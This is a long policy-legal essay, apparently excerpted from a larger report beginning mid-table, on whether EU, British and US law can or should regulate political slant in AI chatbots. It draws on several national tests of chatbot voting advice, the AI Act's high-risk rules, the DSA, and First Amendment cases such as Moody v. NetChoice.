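| ChatGPT, Fidesz profile | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| ChatGPT, Tisza profile | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
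| Gemini, Fidesz profile | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Gemini, Tisza profile | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

ChatGPT named the Democratic Coalition, a small party with little chance of entering parliament, as the closest match in half of its answers to the Tisza profile. It never gave Tisza a percentage score. Its scores were also unstable. For one Fidesz prompt, it rated the match with the Socialist party MSZP at 25 to 35 percent in one answer and 60 to 70 percent in another.

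ChatGPT recognised Fidesz voters only half the time, so the report's summary overstates the result when it describes both systems as consistently recognising them. Ten answers per profile, all collected on one day for each assistant, is also a small sample, and Liberties itself calls the findings indicative. The gap between the two parties is still too wide to dismiss as chance, at least for Gemini. The most likely cause is outdated knowledge. Tisza became a major party only in 2024, and every answer to its profile from either assistant discussed parties that were not standing in the election. If outdated knowledge is the cause, this would be a clear example of case A, the lean that nobody intended. Whatever the cause, it would have worked against the main opposition party.

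Liberties wanted the Commission to treat ChatGPT and Gemini as very large online search engines under the DSA. The Commission has since designated ChatGPT, but not the Gemini app. Liberties also planned to use its full study to press for enforcement of the AI Act, though it thought it was unclear how the law applies to chatbots that give political guidance.

A Danish test from February and March 2026 found a different pattern. Researchers built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers to a newspaper's questionnaire. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that chatbots recommended the far-left Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the free-market Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some models never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first. So the errors do not lean in one political direction across Europe, and a regulator would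 have to test each assistant country by country.

### Whether a general assistant is a high-risk system

The AI Act's high-risk category covers uses that are lawful but require extra safeguards. Point 8(b) of Annex III, which lists these uses, includes systems "intended to be used" to sway the result of an election or referendum, or the way people vote. People must also be directly exposed to the system's output, so a program that schedules a party's rallies does not count. An assistant plainly meets that condition, so the dispute is about the word "intended".

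Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends, as specified in the instructions, advertising, statements and technical documents. No leading company advertises its assistant as a way to influence elections. Atkinson and Saproza cite a 2024 statement in which OpenAI said it had told ChatGPT not to recommend candidates, even when users explicitly ask. On a literal reading, point 8(b) would cover little besides a party's campaign chatbot.

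The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, take a broader view. Their examples of high-risk systems include an AI voting aid that asks about a person's views and presents the closest party. The Commission includes it even if the provider favours no party and only wants to help people choose, because personalised recommendations can steer voters. Under paragraph 441, the system does not have to actually change anyone's vote. An authority would therefore avoid most of the problems of proof that make the manipulation ban so hard to apply to slant.

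Under paragraph 437, general-purpose assistants stay outside the category if they have sufficient safeguards against influencing elections. For example, an assistant might clearly reply that it cannot give voting advice, or provide only neutral, factual information, such as how to register and where to find the parties' websites. The paragraph does not specify what happens to an assistant without such safeguards, but paragraph 12, in the chapter on general principles, comes close to doing so. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's marketing or examples promote it.

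*Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), by the Brussels-based democracy group European Partnership for Democracy, interprets these passages as covering any general chatbot that lacks a safeguard against election questions, which the law would then treat like a dedicated voting aid. The group welcomes the change because it had previously thought the intent requirement would exclude almost every system. But it complains that the point is "somewhat buried in the drafting" and wants the Commission to state it as a clear rule.

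The group is probably right that, under the draft, an all-purpose assistant that recommends parties on request, with nothing to stop it, would qualify as high-risk. It is less certain that the Court of Justice would agree. Paragraph 437 also requires a system to be "specifically intended" to affect voters' choices, and excludes one that is merely capable of doing so. A provider could argue that paragraph 12 replaces its actual intention with one assigned by the Commission. The Commission can answer that the Act's definition refers to advertising, and that a company which offers help with any question has described a very wide use. That answer is reasonable, but the same logic could make a general assistant high-risk for screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness, which gives companies a strong reason to contest it. The guidelines will not bind the courts even in their final form,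 which the European Partnership for Democracy expected by the end of 2026.

The focus on declared purposes creates an odd result in case B, where the owner orders the lean. An owner who secretly tells staff to favour one party before an election has the aim that point 8(b) describes, but will not mention it in the instructions or the advertising. The draft's focus on "underlying objectives" supports coverage, but the Act's definition refers to what the provider has specified. If the assistant also gives voting advice without safeguards, an authority could rely on that and ignore the secret order. If the assistant declines to give advice and only praises the favoured party's policies, the authority would need the order as evidence and would have to persuade a court that a concealed purpose counts.

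### What the high-risk duties would change

A provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, examine its training data for biases likely to harm fundamental rights, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) lists technical documentation and human oversight among the core obligations. The provider must also check that the system complies before selling it and register it in an EU database. These duties apply whichever party the system favours. A provider whose assistant gave the same Hungarian voter a 30 percent match one minute and a 65 percent match the next would struggle to show that it was accurate.

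An Annex III system can be exempt from these duties if it performs only a minor task, such as improving text that a person has already written, but not if it profiles people. An assistant that works out a user's political views from past conversations and recommends a party would almost certainly be profiling that user. The assistant in Case C, which has a concealed lean tailored to each user, would therefore be unlikely to qualify for the exemption if it fell under point 8(b).

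The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, too late for the French presidential election in the spring of 2027. Under paragraph 449 of the draft, the rules apply to systems already on the market before a cut-off date (given as 2 August 2026) only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption should matter little for the leading assistants, because their makers replace the underlying models several times a year.

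Providers can also avoid the duties by making their assistants decline to give voting advice, which would be far cheaper than compliance. Several already do. Before the Spanish general election of 29 November 2026, researchers at the Open University of Catalonia and the firm Science4Insights put 61 political questions to six AI services in four languages. *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (Catalan News, 2026) reports that the services gave a direct recommendation in 10.2 percent of 1,464 answers. Claude and Gemini did so in less than 1 percent of theirs. ChatGPT's rate had fallen from over 43 percent in January to 14.3 percent, while Grok's had risen slightly to 40.6 percent.

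The researchers asked each question only once per language, so small differences may be due to chance, but ChatGPT's rate fell by far too much for chance to explain. The companies had their own reasons to change course. Víctor Gil, one of the researchers, thinks they want to avoid accusations of manipulation. Under the draft's test, Grok would have the weakest claim to sufficient safeguards.

An assistant can refuse to name a party and still slant its answer. In the Hungarian test, the assistants often declined to choose for the user and then described the parties in a way that pointed to one of them. Liberties suggests that the refusal may make the rest of the answer more credible. American evidence from November 2026 shows that the remaining slant can be small and hard to see. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers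 had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask the same questions from their own accounts, with the assistant's memory of earlier conversations switched on and off. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. But with memory on, the answers moved towards the user's own party by a tenth of a standard deviation, mainly through emphasis.

The American figures are preliminary, and AI judges rated the slant. The shift is also towards what the user already believes, whereas case C describes an attempt to win people over. But an authority that counted recommendations would have missed this shift and found almost nothing wrong with ChatGPT. To find more, it would have to use the other part of the Commission's test and decide whether the information about parties was "neutral" and "objective". That would require a baseline for ordinary political answers, which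 the election approach was meant to make unnecessary.

### Political advertising and the DSA's election guidelines

Regulation 2024/900, the EU's law on political advertising, requires advertisers and publishers to label political advertisements and disclose who paid for them and how much. It would apply if a party paid for favourable mentions in an assistant's answers, but it probably does not apply to answers nobody has paid for.

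The Regulation's definition of political advertising does not strictly require payment, since it covers messages "normally" provided for money, through in-house activities or as part of a campaign. The message must come from or on behalf of a political actor, or be both likely and designed to influence a vote or a legislative process. A political lean that arose by accident in training is not designed to influence either, and it has no sponsor to name on a label. The Regulation also excludes editorial content unless a third party has paid for it. It is unclear whether an assistant's answers count as editorial content, but a provider would certainly argue that they do.

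Case B is more open. If a company's owner had staff rewrite the system prompt to help a party win an election, an authority could classify the answers as an in-house message designed to influence the vote. The Regulation would then require disclosure, which is the remedy that best fits a hidden instruction. This reading would be ambitious, because the rules are written for separate messages that a publisher can label one by one, and the slant would run through millions of different conversations, many of which would never mention the party.

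The Commission's election guidelines under the DSA concern the service as a whole, which suits an assistant better. The Commission issued them on 26 March 2024 as best practices for very large platforms and search engines, which must already reduce risks to elections under Article 35. A service need not follow the guidelines, but Rathenau Instituut (2025), a Dutch research body that advises parliament, explains that the service must then show the Commission that its own measures work equally well. The guidelines also encourage services to publish a review after each election.

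The Commission's guidelines recommend that services that generate content mark AI-made material so that people can recognise it, base answers about voting on reliable sources such as electoral authorities, and warn users that the answers may contain errors. They also recommend testing the system for weaknesses before an election and measuring its accuracy. These measures will matter for ChatGPT once its stricter DSA duties begin in January 2027. They would help with the Hungarian failures, since an assistant that consulted the official list of candidates would not recommend a party that was not standing. They would do less about slant, because they mainly target deception and factual error. A provider could follow all of them while its assistant described every party's record accurately but one party's more warmly than another's.

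### How British law judges intention

Britain's Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000 regulates campaigning by organisations other than parties, such as unions and pressure groups. Material falls under the Act if it "can reasonably be regarded as intended" to promote the success of particular parties or candidates, or of those who support a particular policy. The publisher's declared purpose does not decide whether it does, and the material need not name a party. In the year before a general election, an organisation that plans to spend more than £10,000 on such campaigning must notify the Electoral Commission, and the law caps its total spending.

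In case B, this test has an advantage over the AI Act's because an authority could infer the owner's purpose from the assistant's answers, without finding a memo or an incriminating advertisement. If an assistant urged users to vote for one party in the last week of a campaign, a reasonable observer would have little doubt about the purpose. A mild lean would still fail to meet the test, because an answer that puts one side's arguments first looks like an ordinary answer.

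A bigger problem is that the British rules limit spending, and adding a sentence to a system prompt costs almost nothing. Running the assistant costs a great deal, but most of that money pays for answering questions about recipes, homework and computer code, and the Act has no obvious way to work out what share went on campaigning. Britain's newer rule on digital imprints, which requires online campaign material to show who is behind it, has a similar gap. It covers paid advertisements from anyone, but unpaid material only from parties, candidates, registered campaigners and a few others, so an AI company that had never registered as a campaigner would not need to add an imprint to an unpaid answer.

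British law therefore offers the EU a better test of intention but not a ready-made rule. If the Commission's final guidelines let authorities infer a system's purpose from how it behaves, it would be much easier to bring the secret order in case B under point 8(b). But such an inference would be hard to reconcile with the AI Act's definition of purpose, which refers to what the provider has specified.

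### Influence between elections

Even a perfect rule on voting advice would apply only at the last step, and most voters do not choose a party by asking a chatbot in the final week. They bring opinions about immigration, taxes or the police that have formed over years, and an assistant may have contributed to those opinions in conversations that never mentioned an election. Cumulative slant works mainly in this way. A person whose views have shifted could get a recommendation that accurately matches those views, and the earlier influence would still affect the vote. Some moral questions, such as whether eating meat is wrong, may never become election issues.

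Under paragraph 442 of the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system counts as high-risk for its influence on voting only if it was developed for use in the context of an election or referendum. This excludes general recommender systems, even though the Commission accepts that they can influence political opinions. An assistant that favors one side on rent control throughout the year resembles a general recommender system more than a voting aid. The European Partnership for Democracy wants the guidelines to include recommender systems that someone has specifically tuned to promote or suppress electoral content. The same reasoning could cover an assistant deliberately instructed to be partisan, but not one with a slant that nobody chose.

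Supporters of election rules can argue that a narrow rule has a better chance of working. The Dutch authority needed only invented profiles and two public websites to show that chatbots were giving bad voting advice. It did not have to prove that anyone had changed their mind, and its proposed remedy favours no party, because chatbots would simply stop giving voting advice. To enforce a general rule against slant, a regulator would need evidence of the assistant's influence and an agreed standard of balance for every controversial subject. A regulator that lost its first big case on those questions might achieve less than one that enforced a narrow rule every election year.

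This is a good argument for having the narrow rule but a weaker one for having nothing else, because even an enforceable rule can't stop influence it doesn't cover. The approach also loses part of its advantage once assistants stop naming parties, since the remaining slant is in their descriptions, which are as hard to judge during an election as at any other time. Election law is best at preventing assistants from directing voters to the wrong party for the views they type in, but it can do little about how voters came to hold those views.

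### Proposals for voting advice

The most restrictive proposal is for assistants to refuse requests for voting advice. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the Dutch test, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that chatbots should decline these requests just as they already decline to help people make improvised weapons. Such a rule would be simple to write and check, and would bring an assistant within the safeguards that the Commission describes. But voting advice is not dangerous in itself, and refusing would deprive some voters of useful help.

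Atkinson and Saproza tried to measure that help. For each of 6,022 Germans who had voted in the 2025 federal election, they gave Gemini 3 Flash the person's views on taxes, immigration and climate policy, and how much each issue mattered to them. They then compared Gemini's recommendation with the party the person had chosen and with the result of a simple formula. For each party, the formula multiplies the distance between the voter and the party on each issue by the importance the voter gives that issue, then adds up the three results. The party with the lowest total is the best match. For example, a voter at 9 on the 11-point immigration scale who rates the issue 5 out of 5 would add 10 points to the total of a party at 7.

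Gemini's recommendation matched the formula's for just under 70 percent of respondents. For a slim majority, Gemini's choice was closer to their views than the party they had voted for, but for just over 10 percent it risked being a worse match. People with little education or interest in politics, who use traditional voting aids least, gained most. Yet Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as the formula did and hardly ever suggested the left-wing parties Die Linke and BSW.

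The finding that Gemini often came closer than the voters did deserves limited weight, because the comparison covers only three issues and people may sensibly choose a party for its leader, its competence or its chances of governing. The lean towards the AfD matters more, because Gemini and the formula worked from the same information about each voter. Even so, the study is a reason to prefer accuracy requirements to a complete ban, which would remove the much larger share of advice that was right along with the advice that was wrong about the AfD.

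Some developers have tried controlled chatbots instead. Wahl.Chat, which Michel Schimpf and colleagues launched before the 2025 German election, relies on sources such as party manifestos and tells the user when a party has not addressed a point. It attributes claims to the parties rather than presenting them as facts. Naomi Kamoen of Tilburg University helped develop a Dutch chatbot that explains the terms in a voting aid using answers researchers wrote in advance. This makes the Dutch chatbot less flexible, but a person can check every answer before a voter sees it. Schimpf concedes that a determined user can still push Wahl.Chat towards a biased answer.

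A general assistant could borrow from both by declining to choose a party and sending the user to a tested voting aid. Liberties found that ChatGPT and Gemini rarely directed people to more reliable tools. Jianlong Zhu, a researcher at Saarland University, would let people use chatbots to learn about parties but not to get a recommendation, and thinks regulation during campaigns could support that distinction. The distinction is sensible, though the Hungarian answers show how easily a description turns into advice. The European Partnership for Democracy has asked the Commission to specify which safeguards are enough to keep a general chatbot out of the high-risk category. It would be most useful to clarify the position of assistants that decline to recommend a party but still compare the parties, because most of the leading assistants now answer this way.

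## The case that the law should leave lawful slant alone

Many free-speech lawyers and campaigners reject the premise that the law should reach slant if it can, which underlies the arguments for using the DSA, the AI Act, consumer law and election law. They accept that an assistant may be slanted and may change some minds, but they think freedom of expression exists to protect this kind of lawful influence. If they are right, most of the gaps in those laws do not need filling.

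### The free-expression argument

A newspaper can legally campaign for lower taxes for a century and win over millions of readers. Lyons (2026) argues in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that the US Constitution protects many chatbot answers in the same way. Free-speech advocates answer the objection that machines have no rights by pointing to the rights of their users.

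In a September discussion published by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Corbin Barthold of NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, described three separate rights. The first is users' right to receive information, whatever its source. A living reader has a right to read Aristotle, for example, even though Aristotle has no rights under the US Constitution. The second is users' right to the tools of speech, so a state may not get round press freedom by taxing a newspaper's ink. The third, which Barthold deliberately put last, belongs to the companies and covers design choices such as whether an assistant has a sense of humour and how firmly it tells users they are wrong.

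The right to receive information matters for slant because some people want opinionated answers. Someone who asks whether a wealth tax is a good idea may want an opinion rather than a list of considerations, and may choose an assistant for its politics, the way other people choose a newspaper.

Sceptics also object to vague duties. If a company can be fined up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover for "negative effects on civic discourse", and nobody can tell it where those effects begin, it is safest offering an assistant that says little or says what the regulator seems to like. A company worried about a fine might soften an accurate answer like Grok's about right-wing violence. ChatGPT pulled back from giving voting advice before the Spanish election, which shows how quickly an assistant can come to say less even when no law requires it.

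The last objection is about power, because an official who orders a company to correct a slant must first decide what an unslanted answer would be. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) argues that the alternative to treating AI output as speech is a government that determines which outputs AI may give. EFF, an American digital-rights group, warns that without constitutional protection a government could ban chatbots that criticise it. A critic in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* imagines a law under which chatbots may recognise only two genders. People who would trust the present European Commission with this power have to consider who might hold it in ten years.

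This objection is the hardest to answer, but it applies only to rules under which an official judges the answers. The objection to vagueness depends on how legislators draft a duty. The arguments about persuasion and users' rights show that the law should protect an assistant's answers, but the law can still regulate protected speech to some extent.

### Freedom of expression in European law

Article 11 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone freedom of expression, including freedom "to receive and impart information and ideas without interference by public authority". Its second paragraph requires respect for the freedom and pluralism of the media. The Charter binds the Commission whenever it enforces the DSA or the AI Act. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty that binds every EU member state, describes the main right in almost the same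 words. The Charter requires at least as much protection for this right as the Convention gives.

Governments may restrict this right only if the restriction passes three tests. First, it must be "prescribed by law", which the European Court of Human Rights held in *Sunday Times v. United Kingdom* (1979) requires a law precise enough for people to foresee, to a reasonable degree, the consequences of their conduct. Second, it must serve one of the aims listed in Article 10, such as public safety or the rights of others. Third, it must be necessary in a democratic society, meaning it must answer a pressing social need and be proportionate. Article 52 of the Charter sets similar conditions and adds that no restriction may destroy the essence of the right.

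The Strasbourg court applies the third test strictly to political speech, and since *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976) it has protected ideas that "offend, shock or disturb". Both companies and individuals can rely on Article 10. The court does not appear to have ruled on whether an assistant's answers are its provider's own expression. The lack of a ruling matters less because Article 10 also protects the people who read the answers.

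A duty to check an assistant for slant should pass all three tests, because the company knows what it has to do, voters have an interest in fair elections, and the company can still publish any answer it likes. An order to make the answers on immigration more favourable would probably fail the first test, because no EU law sets a limit on how far an assistant may slant its answers. The order would also be hard to justify under the third test, since a regulator could try less intrusive measures first, such as telling users about the slant.

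### What the Commission may demand under the DSA

In *The Digital Services Act's red line*, Husovec (2024), who teaches law at the London School of Economics, derives a limit on the Commission from these principles. He wrote about disinformation rather than assistants. Some critics had predicted that the DSA would turn the Commission into a "Ministry of Truth". Husovec thinks the Act can be abused, but that its design does not lead to that outcome as long as the Commission invents no new rules about what people may say.

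The argument begins with the difference between the DSA's two main duties. Article 34 is procedural and very broad, so a company may have to assess risks from almost any kind of lawful content. Article 35 requires action, and Husovec thinks it is narrower. A company's duty to study a risk does not mean that the Commission may order any remedy for it.

Husovec's argument rests on the division of powers. Under the DSA, parliaments decide which content is illegal, and regulators only carry out those decisions. If the Commission used Article 35 to suppress a kind of lawful statement, it would be legislating without a mandate and taking over decisions that member states never handed to the EU. Even a mild, proportionate restriction would be unlawful, because the Commission would have no power to impose it.

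The red line is therefore that the Commission may demand content-specific measures, which Husovec defines as measures triggered by the meaning of the information, only against illegal content. Where a risk also comes from lawful content, it may demand only content-neutral measures. Husovec's examples include tools that give users more control, and circuit breakers, which slow the spread of any post that is suddenly going viral. A crisis lets the Commission act faster but gives it no extra powers over content. If neutral measures fail, the evidence gathered under the DSA can help parliaments decide whether to pass a new law.

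Slanted answers are lawful and usually true, so the red line should apply to them at least as strictly as to lawful disinformation. The Commission could ask OpenAI to test each new model for political lean, record every change to the system prompt, show its sources and let users switch off personalisation, but it could not tell OpenAI to make ChatGPT more favourable to trade unions or to stop it from arguing against a carbon tax.

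An order to bring any measured lean below a set figure is harder to classify. On Husovec's definition it would probably be content-specific, because nobody can find a lean without reading the answers for their meaning. But the Commission could argue that the order treated left and right alike, concerned the behaviour of a whole system and suppressed no particular opinion. The Commission would have a stronger case if an assistant wrote campaign speeches for one party and refused to write them for another, because an inspector can see unequal refusals without judging either party's views.

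Husovec's argument has a gap that matters more for assistants than for social networks. The red line binds the Commission but not companies, so a company that wants good relations with its regulator may "volunteer" for a change that the regulator could never have ordered. An assistant's provider could make that change overnight, without attracting notice, through a small edit to the system prompt.

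### *Moody v. NetChoice* and editorial choices

The Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) is the leading American decision on whether a state may correct a private company's slant. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws meant to stop large social networks from suppressing conservative views. The Texas law barred platforms with more than 50 million monthly American users from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint.

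Writing for the majority in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Justice Elena Kagan compared a platform that selects and ranks posts under its own rules to a newspaper that chooses what goes on its opinion page, since both create something expressive out of other people's words. Texas defended its law as correcting a bias, but Kagan answered that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance its own idea of ideological balance. *Moody Decision Confirms First Amendment Protects Online Platforms* (Sieff, Kumar and Gossett, 2024) reads the decision as protecting editorial choices even when a company makes them through algorithms.

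The decision also bears on AI assistants. If Texas could not rebalance Facebook's feed, it would be strange if it could rebalance ChatGPT's answers, since an assistant's maker influences the words themselves and not just their arrangement.

However, *Moody* settles less than this suggests. The Court held only that the lower courts had analysed the two laws incorrectly, and it sent both cases back. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two colleagues, called the rest of the majority opinion non-binding. In a footnote quoted in the JOLT Digest, from Harvard's journal of law and technology, the majority also left open a question about algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online" and apply no content standards of the company's own. Courts hearing cases against Meta and TikTok have since relied on that footnote.

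In a passage quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett accepted that the First Amendment protects people who write an algorithm to carry out their own editorial decision. She was less sure about a company that hands the decision to an AI tool, a case even closer to assistants, because it may then be unclear whether any human made an expressive choice.

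These doubts affect the three test cases differently. In case B, the owner orders the lean, so a human has made an editorial choice. This is the instruction that worries people most, but under *Moody* it has the best claim to protection as the company's own speech. In case A, the lean arose by accident, so no one made such a choice. The Cato Institute (2026) replies, drawing on a 1995 case about a parade in Boston, that a speaker need not intend one particular message to keep its rights. But parade organisers choose who marches, while a developer may not know that its model leans. In case C, the assistant adapts to each user but pushes them all towards one view, so it does not "respond solely" to their behaviour and the footnote would not remove its protection.

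*In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, by the privacy group EPIC, reads *Moody* more narrowly than the technology companies do. EPIC points out that a government may still regulate editorial choices if it has a valid reason. But EPIC agrees that wanting to balance the range of views online is not one, so critics and supporters of regulation largely agree on the point that matters most for slant.

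### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first American case to directly raise the question of whether the First Amendment covers what a chatbot writes. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. The company asked the court to dismiss the suit on free-speech grounds, and in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused.

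The headline of Courthouse News' *Florida judge rules AI chatbots not protected by First Amendment* (2025) overstates the ruling. Judge Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", which left the question for later in the case. According to the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University, she also let Character AI rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. These two parts of the ruling are in tension, since a right to receive speech seems to require speech. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* adds that a company's role in a free-speech case is unclear if it does not claim to be the publisher.

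The parties settled before any court answered the question. *When Chatbots Talk*, by midwesterncitizen, reports that the settlement was part of a package covering similar suits in Florida, New York, Colorado and Texas. A second case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, helps only indirectly. In it, a Georgia court applied a First Amendment standard to a claim that ChatGPT had defamed a radio host. *The Listener's First Amendment*, a student law review article, infers that the court treated the output as capable of defaming a person, but notes that the court never decided whether the output was speech. The article argues that judges should stop looking for a speaker and begin with the listener's rights, as Barthold does.

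Later rulings have not settled the matter either. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose refused requests by several large technology companies in a case about social media. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) strongly criticises the court's reasoning, which it summarises as protecting blocking speech but not recommending it. If other courts adopted that distinction, an assistant that volunteers suggestions might have less protection than one that declines to answer. OpenAI is also relying on the First Amendment in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University. The victim's widow was still contesting that defence in October 2026, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

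These suits concern deaths, and courts can hold a company liable for some harm without deciding whether a state may regulate its politics. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* treats a rule's aim and its effect on speech as decisive. A judge could let a grieving family's claim proceed and still strike down a law that dictated the views chatbots express on abortion. Megan Iorio of EPIC made a similar point at the September discussion, arguing that many design choices are not expressive but that government control over the viewpoints people encounter is the core danger the First Amendment guards against.

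### Viewpoint-based and viewpoint-neutral rules

American courts call a law about speech content-based if it applies because of the speech's subject or message, and viewpoint-based if it favours one side. Content-based laws usually face strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The government must prove that it has a compelling interest and has chosen the least restrictive way to serve it. Judges are most suspicious of viewpoint-based laws, because a government that can favour one side of a debate can also protect itself from criticism.

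A law that forbade assistants to argue for lower immigration would fail this test. The state could claim an interest in fair elections, but the law would still let assistants argue for higher immigration, and the state could publish its own information instead of restricting anyone else's speech. A law that required balance without naming a side could fail too. The Texas law looked even-handed, but Kagan concluded that it would probably fail even a more lenient test than strict scrutiny, because its purpose was to change the mix of views.

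A viewpoint-neutral duty applies whichever views an assistant expresses. Disclosure is the main example, and it has done better in court. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a general description of the data they used to train their models. xAI argued that the law forced it to speak, but Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend it in March 2026 (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). Bernal reasoned that the information could help people decide whether to rely on a model (Tech Newsday, *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*).

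xAI has appealed, and Lawfare explains that the result may depend on how strictly the appeal court reviews the law. The case has divided free-speech advocates from AI companies. In Knight Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, a free-speech institute at Columbia University sides with California and argues that governments should have "substantial leeway" to require accurate information about commercial products.

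Disclosure rules can still go too far. In 2024 the same appeal court blocked part of another California law, which required social networks to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. The judges thought this forced companies to take positions on contested political questions. Making a company publish its system prompt would be easier to defend than making it declare how left-wing its assistant is, because the prompt already exists and the declaration would be much closer to what the court blocked.

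A suit in Colorado could test a more demanding duty, set by a state law that requires developers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026) reports xAI's complaint that the law would make it build "the state's preferred views" into its models. The US Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side but relied on equal protection, not free speech, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. A magistrate judge paused enforcement in April 2026 at the request of all sides, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports, so the pause does not show that xAI's argument is right. A ruling that a duty to correct biased output compels speech would be a strong argument against any American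 duty to correct political slant.

### The House Judiciary Committee's criticism of the DSA

The US House Judiciary Committee, chaired by the Republican Jim Jordan, has turned the free-expression argument into a political campaign against the DSA. In *The Foreign Censorship Threat* (2025), the committee's Republican staff called Articles 34 and 35 the core of a "comprehensive digital censorship law". They emphasised that Recital 84 covers information that is not illegal, and concluded that platforms must ultimately remove whatever European regulators consider misleading or hateful. Their exhibits included Commission material from a closed workshop in May 2025, which labelled the phrase "we need to take back our country" in a fictional post as illegal hate speech.

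A second report, the House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), alleged a ten-year campaign in which the Commission used more than 100 meetings to press platforms into adopting stricter rules. The staff argued that this also restricted Americans' speech, because most platforms apply one set of rules worldwide. By then the committee had subpoenaed ten companies for their communications with foreign governments. It added OpenAI to the list in November 2025, nine months before the Commission designated ChatGPT.

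Thomas (2026), in *Is the EU really censoring Americans, interfering in elections*, reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier called the allegations "pure nonsense" and argued that the DSA protects speech from the platforms. Regnier said that Meta made 24.5 million moderation decisions in the EU in the first half of 2025 and reversed almost 30 percent of them, and he credited the reversals to the DSA. Virkkunen (2026), the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had told the European Parliament in January that the Commission enforces the DSA regardless of users' political views.

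The committee is wrong about what the Digital Services Act requires. Article 35 lists many measures other than removal, and fact-checkers in EDMO's *US House Judiciary Chair Jim Jordan’s statement about DSA* rejected Jordan's claim that the Act makes platforms systematically remove lawful content. The Commission fined X €120 million for deceptive design, poor advertising transparency and obstacles to researchers, although the committee's staff presented the fine as the climax of a censorship campaign. *Will a New Congress Ease the Pressure on Europe’s Digital Regulations?* (Jahangir and Jackson, 2026) describes the committee's reports as often "untethered to facts".

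Some of the committee's documents still support the narrower worry about vague duties. In 2024 TikTok adopted new worldwide rules, including one against "misinformation that undermines public trust". According to an internal document, the changes were made mainly to comply with the DSA. The Act contains no such ban, so TikTok seems to have gone further than the law required, as sceptics would predict. In August 2024 Thierry Breton, then a commissioner, also wrote to Musk to warn him about the DSA just before Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X. Breton issued no order and the Commission distanced itself from the letter, but the episode shows how an official can apply pressure without using formal powers.

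The Commission's best evidence does not apply to assistants. Users can appeal when a platform removes their posts, and Regnier's figures show that some appeals succeed, but someone who receives a blander answer because the company feared a fine has nothing to appeal and will probably never know. The worry about effects abroad also differs for assistants, because a company could limit a new system prompt to European users, whereas a retrained model would usually give its altered answers everywhere.

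Jordan will lose the chairmanship in January 2027, after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections. David Kaye, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, told Jahangir and Jackson that the chairmanship will go to Jamie Raskin, a Democrat who has opposed the campaign. The Trump administration can still pressure Brussels by other means.

### Pluralism, scale and freedom of thought

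Supporters of regulation can use the DSA to answer the worry about blandness. An assistant that refused every political question would put freedom of information at risk, and the company would have to assess that risk under Article 34. This reading of the law is sound, but it is a weaker guide to what companies will do, because a scandal about one biased answer is more likely to attract a regulator's attention than many evasive ones.

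A broader reply is that freedom of expression sometimes requires governments to act. The Strasbourg court has held, mainly in cases about television, that states have a positive obligation to secure pluralism by creating conditions in which the public can find a real range of views. This gives European legislators a legitimate aim for a law on assistants, but the law must still be precise and proportionate. The obligation does not necessarily require each assistant to be balanced, because several assistants with different and openly declared leanings could also provide a range of views. It therefore supports rules on disclosure and on switching between assistants more clearly than rules on the answers themselves. The First Amendment limits what government may do and imposes no similar obligation.

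Some would treat an assistant differently from an ordinary speaker because of its scale. A reader of a conservative newspaper knows its politics and can see other newspapers on the same shelf, while an assistant as widely used as ChatGPT presents itself as a source of general help. In Europe this difference can affect whether a restriction is proportionate, since restricting a dominant service may meet a need that restricting a small one would not. It also justifies reserving the DSA's heaviest duties for the largest services.

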